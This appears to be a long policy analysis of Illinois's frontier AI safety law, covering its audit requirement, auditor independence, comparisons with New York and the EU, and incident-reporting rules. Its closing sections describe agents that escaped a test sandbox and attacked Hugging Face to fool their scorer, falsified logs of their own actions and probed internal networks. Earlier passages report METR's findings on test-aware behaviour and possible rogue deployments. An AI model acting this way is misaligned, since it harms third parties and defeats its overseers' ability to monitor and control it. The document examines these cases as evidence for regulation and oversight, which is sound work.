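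Access to internal records could also help auditors assess ambiguous promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only public documents, but an auditor could look for internal guidance from before the release. OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if staff had consistently applied the company's reading of the framework for months, but it would look more like an excuse if that reading first appeared in the week of the release.

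### Following a weak plan

Even a thorough audit can approve a company with a poor framework. Dougherty reported that Scott Wisor of Secure AI made this criticism at the signing but still called the Act a "huge step forward". Next, he wants more outside evaluation of the models' risks, including judgements on when a model is ready for release.

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can design a new pathogen entirely on its own. The company tests a model, finds that it can't do this but can guide a trained biologist through most of the work, and releases it without extra safeguards. The auditor would find full compliance. The danger comes from the threshold, which the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge.

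Trade groups called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center responded by defending the narrower audit, arguing that experts still dispute how to measure safety. A compliance audit largely avoids the need for agreed safety standards because the developer supplies the standard. It also weakens TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations", since checking whether a company ran a test it promised is far less subjective than deciding whether a model is safe.

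The Center also wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework, so the two sides disagree mostly about timing. The Center has the better argument for 2028. If Illinois had told auditors to certify models as safe, each auditing firm would have had to invent its own test, and a developer could have chosen the firm with the easiest one. A safety certificate might also have given the public more confidence than the evidence justified.

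But disputed benchmarks don't justify everything the Act leaves out. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to recognise that a promise is too vague to check. As introduced, New York's bill required the developer's protocol to be detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Didech's HB 3506 would have required the auditor to identify unclear passages. Illinois enacted neither rule. An auditor could still mention vague passages when describing its method, or in its recommendations if it finds a deviation, but the Act doesn't require it to. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their commitments few and vague, since that makes the audit easier to pass.

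### New York's missing audit

The successive texts of New York's bill show that the state's law does not require an audit, but published accounts conflict. Latham & Watkins listed an audit as not required. The NYU Stern Center wrote that the state "had initially passed" a similar audit requirement before removing it. Dougherty reported that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

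Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2025, with a yearly audit much like the one Illinois later adopted. Some of the wording is identical, including the start date of 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The next version, Senate bill 6953-A, kept the audit. Opponents singled it out by section number in a letter that appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They treated the audit as part of a system of pre-release checks, although the bill required it once a year and didn't make any release depend on it.

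The third version, 6953-B, removed the audit. The New York State Senate and Assembly passed that version in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19, 2025, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). An amendment replaced the whole text in March 2026 but didn't restore the audit. Instead, the New York State Senate required a developer only to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

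The NYU Stern Center was therefore right that New York dropped an audit, but the legislature had never passed one. None of the four texts contains a one-time audit. Dougherty's version may come from a misreading of the 90-day clause, which set the date of the first yearly audit. JD Supra's legal summary *From Transparency to Oversight* also mistakenly lists "audit" among the duties the RAISE Act imposes.

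New York may yet get its audit back. On May 15, 2026, while SB 315 was moving through the Illinois Senate, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Act to amend the general business law and the public officers law* (2026). It would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The bill answers several of the problems with the Illinois audit:

- The verifier would have to report where a framework needs more clarity and detail.
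- It would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.
- It would publish the summary itself, within 60 days of completing the report.
- State officials could inspect the full report on request.
- From 2029, developers could use only verifiers that the state had accredited, and the state could stop a verifier's employees from joining a developer for a time.

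The bill is less open than the Illinois Act in one respect, because the public would see only the summary. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *S 10373* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to a committee on the day Gounardes introduced it.

His newer proposal, the RAISE Act 2.0 of October 2026, goes beyond compliance. StateScoop reported that state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, which is close to what Wisor wants for Illinois. Shanklin (2026) reports in *New York will independently test AI models* that a state research center also plans to test models itself.

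### Outside testing under the European code

The European Union already expects outsiders to test the models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to test its most advanced models for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. It includes the evaluators' reports, where available, in the risk report it sends to the EU's AI Office.

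The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second case could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

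The Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. Under the code, the company mainly checks this itself. At least once a year, a signatory assesses whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it. No outsider has to confirm the assessment, though the AI Office can ask questions.

The two systems therefore catch different failures. In the pathogen example, European evaluators might discover that the model could guide a trained biologist, regardless of the company's threshold. They would be less likely to notice that the company had skipped an internal review it had promised, because they examine the model, not the company's records. An Illinois auditor should find the skipped review but could miss the dangerous capability.

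A developer that has signed the European code and falls under the Illinois Act will face both kinds of check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU's AI Act still requires Meta to evaluate any model with systemic risk, but neither that law nor the Illinois Act requires outside evaluators. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore pass its Illinois audit every year without anyone outside the company having tested its models.

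## Who could carry out the audits, and whether such audits work

The trade groups that opposed the audit argued that nobody was ready to perform it. TechNet objected that there were no national standards, "certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", Dougherty reported. NetChoice (2026) said there were "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for this work. In a letter to Senator Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association warned that companies might break the law simply because there are too few qualified firms to hire.

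Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, argued that time alone wouldn't fix this. In her testimony to the House, Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, conceded that auditors might eventually appear. Her complaint was that the bill set up no process for writing standards or certifying anyone, so companies would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do the impossible. (The maximum for a first violation is $1 million.)

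Some of that testimony was about provisions that aren't in SB 315. Bos objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of risks to children, both of which resemble parts of Didech's HB 4705. She left these points out of her June 2 letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit. SB 315 requires the auditor to check compliance with Section 10 and lists what the report must contain, but Bos also claimed that the bill didn't specify what an audit should assess.

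The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted Illinois to study independent audits first. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) cited Virginia as the model. Virginia has told its technology department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist, whether the state could license independent verifiers, and what overseeing them would cost.

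The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought the objection was weak. It replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement itself should encourage firms to build the expertise. The second point is persuasive, because an accounting firm has little reason to hire AI safety specialists until a client needs them, and a feasibility study wouldn't create that demand. The Act would also require very few audits, only five a year if five companies are large frontier developers.

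But the objection has some merit, because demand for audits can produce bad auditors as well as good ones, and the Act provides no way to tell them apart before they start work.

### What the accountants' phrase could mean

The Act borrows the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" from financial auditing. These standards require auditors to plan their work, gather evidence and be independent. Auditors must also stay sceptical, concentrate on errors large enough to matter, and claim no more than the evidence supports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the standards for audits of private companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed on the stock market and inspects the firms that do them.

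In a financial audit, accounting principles tell a company how to value a factory or when to record a sale, while auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the accounts against those principles. Under SB 315, Section 10 and the developer's own framework take the place of the accounting principles. NetChoice conflates the two kinds of rules when it treats the lack of agreed safety standards as proof that no audit is possible.

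Accountants also have standards for work other than financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' attestation standards cover examinations of whether an organisation complied with a law or contract, and an international standard, ISAE 3000, covers assurance on non-financial matters generally. An auditor could use either to decide how many release decisions to sample, or what to do when a log conflicts with an executive's account, but neither would help much with the technical tests.

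Eight organisations that test AI models, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the forum's standard, AEF-1, as the first for evaluations of frontier AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and limits on their access, forbids payment that depends on the results, and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. It could reasonably count as "best practices" under the Act, but it would be hard to call it "generally accepted" while only the evaluators themselves have agreed to it.

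OpenAI has suggested that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, should write auditing standards. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins cited only a June executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new models, and the firm treated a federal framework with audits as a future possibility. A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license independent verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

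In the first audits, auditors will most likely use accountants' rules for evidence and reporting, and AEF-1 for anything that involves testing a model. The Act doesn't say who decides whether that combination is good enough. A court would consider the question only if the attorney general argued that a developer's audit fell short.

### Accountants and model testers

Latham & Watkins expected few auditors to meet the Act's requirements at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may be too close to the companies. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI expects the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to carry out the audits, and possibly METR, Transluce or the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

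The Big Four accounting firms can meet the competence requirement fairly easily. They already know how to sample records, test internal controls and handle confidential information. A firm with no AI safety experts could bring in a specialist group during 2027 and cite that work when it bids for an audit in 2028.

Independence is a problem for the large accounting firms because they are also important customers and partners of the AI companies. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to about 470,000 staff. A firm that earns money by selling a developer's product arguably has the kind of "financial interest" that the Act forbids. A firm that only buys the product probably doesn't, but it may be reluctant to embarrass a company whose tools it has recommended to its own clients.

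METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, has the opposite strengths. Its expertise is beyond serious doubt, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, a benefit that hardly gives it a stake in a developer's success. Under the Act, a developer "may" pay its auditor, so METR could do an audit for free and keep its rule against accepting company funding.

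Capacity is a harder problem for METR. Brundage and colleagues estimated that it had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside the companies. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had about 15 to 20 staff. A firm of Apollo's size could examine whether a developer's tests for deception were sound, but it would struggle to review the whole company's controls, publications and security as well, so it makes more sense as a subcontractor.

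AVERI is closer to a research institute for the auditing profession than to an established audit firm. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some developers already hire ordinary cybersecurity auditors. These auditors could check who has access to a server that stores model weights, but Brundage and colleagues found that auditing for AI-specific security problems was much less developed.

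A joint team therefore looks like the best option, and the Act permits it. An accounting firm or similar organisation would lead the audit and sign the report, while technical evaluators would judge the tests. However, the lead firm might sign conclusions it doesn't understand, or the evaluators might see only what the lead firm passes on to them.

Individual auditors may have conflicts of interest too. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, often because they used to work there. The Act's ban applies to the "third party", which most naturally means the auditing firm. For the people on the audit team, the report need only disclose their conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts take part if they disclose their shares, but would bar lead auditors from owning any directly, which the Act doesn't clearly do.

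### Four levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for how such audits should work. Many of the co-authors come from organisations that could be paid to do audits, including Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have some interest in seeing audits spread. Different co-authors wrote different parts, and not all of them endorse everything in the paper.

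The proposal goes well beyond a compliance check. An auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate conclusion about one model can be misleading. For example, a company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on a research server.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

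| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What could still go undetected | Rough cost | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | A model's answers and reasoning, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Part of the model's inner workings, decision records, training logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
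| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

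The cost figures are rough guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

The Illinois audit has no assigned level, but its subject fits AAL-2 best. A sample conclusion for that level is that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure, which is what an auditor checking a framework needs to establish. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An auditor who did that in Illinois could truthfully report finding no material deviations without having looked hard for them.

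The Act gives the auditor a right to all "reasonably necessary" materials, which should be enough for AAL-2. Whether the auditor uses that right will depend partly on the contract and the fee. The Act doesn't require the auditor to state the assurance level, though a one-line statement would have been easy to require, so readers will have to work it out from the method described in the report.

On these estimates, cost is a weak objection to the audits. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 0.2 percent of its revenue, and OpenAI or Google a far smaller share. Preparing records and answering the auditor's questions would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

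Brundage and colleagues also want the institutions that the trade groups say are missing. They propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body like the PCAOB to set standards, inspect audits and remove bad auditors. They warn that demanding more than a young market can deliver encourages firms to cut corners. But they think wide coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable, and they don't treat the missing institutions as a reason to delay audits.

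### Reviews that have already happened

Outsiders have already reviewed some companies' confidential safety evidence and published their disagreements with the companies. The best examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The first of these concerned a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage their users' work. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions and obtained further private evidence in writing and conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

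In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible", but found several steps in the argument weak. METR worried most that the model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

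METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

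An Illinois auditor would only have to check whether Anthropic carried out the assessment its framework promised, not whether the assessment was good. But anyone with access to the underlying records can find an error like the miscounted survey answer, and its discovery is a reasonable argument against the claim that no method for this work exists.

METR also reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it robust enough to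 survive serious efforts to find and stop it.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could remove or anonymise its private information, and could leave the project without any announcement. METR took no money from the companies, but it acknowledged that depending on their goodwill affected its work. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

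Because the audit is compulsory, a large developer in Illinois can't quietly abandon it over findings it dislikes. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic was authorised to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so. Companies in Illinois will still have some leverage over evaluators, because an evaluator that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

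### When the audited party picks the auditor

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. As in Illinois, the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

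The economists randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under different rules. For those plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step the study calls back-checks. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when the true figure was about 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mainly from the worst polluters.

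Because the plants received all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution audits are also easier to check than AI audits. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with the auditor's, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's risk assessment was reasonable. The auditors' incentives also differ. The Gujarat auditors sold a cheap, routine service to many small plants and filed their reports with the regulator. An Illinois auditor will sign a public report about one of the most closely watched companies in the world, so it has more to lose from a false one. The finding should apply best to factual matters, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it claimed.

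New York City offers a case closer to AI. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues reported that 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

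Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8 between the tools' selection rates for different groups. US officials commonly suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The study could not distinguish these explanations.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the same law was working badly. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

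Illinois will probably avoid the worst of these problems, because the law's thresholds are numerical, it covers a handful of prominent companies, and the auditor has a legal right to the necessary materials. A company that skipped its audit would be easy to spot. But the disagreement over who is qualified could easily recur, because "demonstrated competence" can be interpreted in many ways.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a larger test of compliance audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor each year to check how they handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The first reports came out in late November 2024. Most of the companies had hired a Big Four accounting firm, while X used FTI Consulting and Wikipedia used Holistic AI. Auditors had taken on a new and difficult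 subject within about two years of the law's adoption. However, the European Commission had issued detailed rules on how to conduct the audits, and Illinois auditors have no such rules.

Some of the European auditors gave negative opinions on compliance with particular duties, so auditors paid by a company don't always give it a clean report. But nobody repeated a random sample of the audits, so the reports can't show how many violations the auditors missed. The audits also played little part in the first major enforcement case. The Commission announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, four months before X's first audit report appeared, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

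### The safeguards Illinois left out

The Illinois Act has none of the main features of the Gujarat experiment. The developer picks and pays its own auditor, and no one repeats any of the auditor's work. The Act bans payments that depend on the result, but Gujarat's plants got the readings they wanted without an explicit bonus, because auditors knew the plants would be hiring again the next year.

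A small market makes that pressure worse. In other professions, auditors may have to show that no single client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A specialist firm that audited all five large developers at the same price, and did nothing else, would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and the Act sets no limit. A Big Four accounting firm wouldn't depend on the audit fee, but it might hope to sell the developer other services.

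Central payment would be fairly simple to arrange. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge. Brundage and colleagues consider a levy like this, along with payment by insurers or regulators, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before it became customary for developers to pay their own auditors, a practice the Illinois law encourages.

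Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be harder. If only four teams can do the work and two have conflicts with a given developer, choosing at random between the other two achieves little. Random assignment would also require an official list of qualified auditors, which Illinois doesn't have. Illinois could delay the requirement until the profession grows, as New York's pending bill would do with accreditation.

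Back-checks would be the most useful addition for the first few years. Each year, a second team paid by the state could repeat part of one audit, checking a dozen promises from a developer's framework against the same records to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. One competent team would be enough, provided it hadn't done the original audit, and every auditor would know that its report might be chosen. The legislature would first have to give the second team a right to see the company's records, because the Act gives access only to the auditor the developer hires.

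## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The state relies on these reports to learn of serious failures sooner than it would from an audit, which covers a company's past year. The deadlines are short, but very few events qualify. California defines these incidents the same way, and its officials decided that the definition didn't cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

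### Four kinds of incident

The Illinois General Assembly defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

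The first three require actual harm. For stolen weights or a loss of control, even a minor injury to one person is enough, but property damage doesn't count. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer wouldn't have to tell Illinois, although Didech's HB 4705 would have required it to.

Read naturally, the second kind of incident requires that harm on a catastrophic scale has occurred, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Suppose terrorists use a model's advice to release a nerve agent that kills 30 people and injures ten. The developer could argue that it has nothing to report, because the toll is below the threshold and nobody lost control of the model. The state could sensibly reply that the release created a risk of far more deaths and that this risk materialised in part, but the Act's wording doesn't clearly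 support that argument.

Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it must meet several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so tricking a customer into switching off the customer's own monitoring isn't enough. The deception must serve to subvert controls or monitoring, which excludes merely lying about having finished a task. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the Act gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

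Illinois took this definition from California's SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had compromised with that bill's opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

### The two clocks

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to both the Agency and the attorney general. The period starts when the developer knows enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its investigation to finish. If it learns enough at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday.

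The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. An engineer might see the evidence a week before any manager hears of it. The state would want to count from when the engineer saw it, while the company would want to count from when the manager heard. The incident section also doesn't require developers to look for incidents, so a company with poor monitoring may learn the facts late and still report on time.

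California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A reasonable belief normally comes before a firm conclusion, so a developer might argue that the "or" lets it count from the later date. Illinois uses only the earlier starting point, which removes that argument.

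If a developer finds that an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* noted that this notice is separate from the 72-hour report. The notice needn't go to the Agency.

The emergency rule has an odd gap because it applies only to a critical safety incident, which usually means that someone has already died or been injured. If a developer finds that a user is using a model to plan a poisoning for next week, the Act doesn't require the developer to call the police, because none of the four events has happened yet. Most companies would call anyway, and other laws may require it. The rule works better for a continuing danger, such as a stolen model that has injured one person and is still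 running.

### What happens to a report

The developer's report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It needn't explain the cause, identify victims or describe what the developer has fixed. The state's reporting system must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model, although that isn't on the list of what the developer must report.

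A developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it, but the incident section doesn't require it to, even if it reports one injury on Monday and discovers five more on Thursday. Allowing amendments still makes the 72-hour deadline more reasonable, since early accounts of a complicated failure are often wrong.

The Agency and the attorney general must review every report from a developer. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify what it should involve, and the incident section gives officials no power to demand more documents or order a model taken offline. Members of the public, including companies that a model has harmed, can also report incidents, but officials may choose not to review those reports.

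Officials may pass incident reports to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies". They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list doesn't include other states or foreign governments, so Illinois officials have no express permission to share a report with their counterparts in California and New York, even though the developer will often have to file a report in all three states.

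The public can't obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the exemption never expires. California has a similar rule, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies sent to its legislature may have trade secrets removed. Secrecy is reasonable while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but it is harder to justify years after the developer has fixed it, when other companies could learn from the case.

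The list of exempt records also contains a drafting error. It covers employee reports made "under Section 30", but Section 30 deals with duties under other laws, and the protections for employees are in Section 20. A court would probably treat the reference as a mistake, but until the legislature corrects it, employees can't be certain that the exemption covers their reports.

By January 1, 2029, and every year after that, the Agency must send the governor and the General Assembly a report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. The Act doesn't require the Agency to publish the report, though Morrison Foerster called it public. The Act also doesn't include it among the exempt records, so a journalist could probably obtain a copy. The first report could cover two full years of incidents.

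The Agency's reports to the legislature will be difficult to anonymise because only about five large developers exist. If a report describes a single loss of control, readers may easily guess the company. If the Agency removes enough detail to prevent that, the legislature may learn very little.

Only California has practical experience with incident reporting so far. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Illinois has to build a similar system. Cal OES doesn't appear to have disclosed how many reports it received in 2026. Its first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, two years before Illinois's. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

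### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability. OpenAI gave the agents software to break into and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages and get online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They took login credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

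METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

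METR's access was limited. Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse the records, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". They didn't examine the warnings in May or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR said that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions.

The Act wasn't in force in July, but the incident is a good test of its definition. The incident must first involve a frontier model. OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale, but didn't give the training compute for either. Both probably took more than 10^26 operations to train.

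Although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, the first and third kinds of incident don't apply because nobody is known to have died or been injured.

The incident resembles the second kind, but the reported damage is too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the ways the Act lists that a catastrophe can happen. Stolen code counts as property because the definition includes intangible property, but neither OpenAI's account nor METR's describes losses anywhere near $1 billion.

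The remaining question is deception, where the answer is uncertain. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, they had disguised some of what they did, though only on a small scale. This is clearly deceptive, but it is less clear that they did it to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". They were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI could describe this as cheating on a test. The state could answer that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that staff rely on the same records to see what agents have done.

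SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI might also argue that this exclusion applies to its test, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in stating that SB 53 expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of the assigned software, and it didn't intend the agents to falsify their records or leave the test environment. A general exclusion for evaluations would also be unwise, because it would cover the stage at which a company first learns what a new model can do.

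The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the Act requires the deception itself to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days to attack a real company, which is good evidence of increased risk, but the falsified records were a small part of that event. OpenAI could also argue that it never intended to release the main model involved, and that its public products have safeguards that the test lacked.

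The attack probably falls just outside the definition, though there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told that state's legislature on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He testified 16 days before METR published its evidence on falsified records, and Illinois officials don't have to follow his interpretation.

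### When the clock would have started

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack. For each set of facts, the table shows when a report would have been due if those facts had been enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | Illinois deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were exchanging messages and one had reached the internet without permission | May 29 | June 10 |
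| June 27 | Agents in the hacking test were probing the internal research network | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5 | Someone had taken administrator control of an internal system that the agents used | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20 | The agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

On June 27, the staff on call linked the activity to the test but decided not to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. It resumed hacking tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages. Whether a report was late could therefore have depended on whose knowledge starts the reporting period.

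The events of July 5 show why the difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters, although OpenAI probably didn't know enough that day to have to report in either state. Nobody had been injured, and the evidence of deception came later. If a report had been required, Illinois's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended. Even with a report on July 8, Illinois would have had only three days to understand the warning and persuade OpenAI to act on it.

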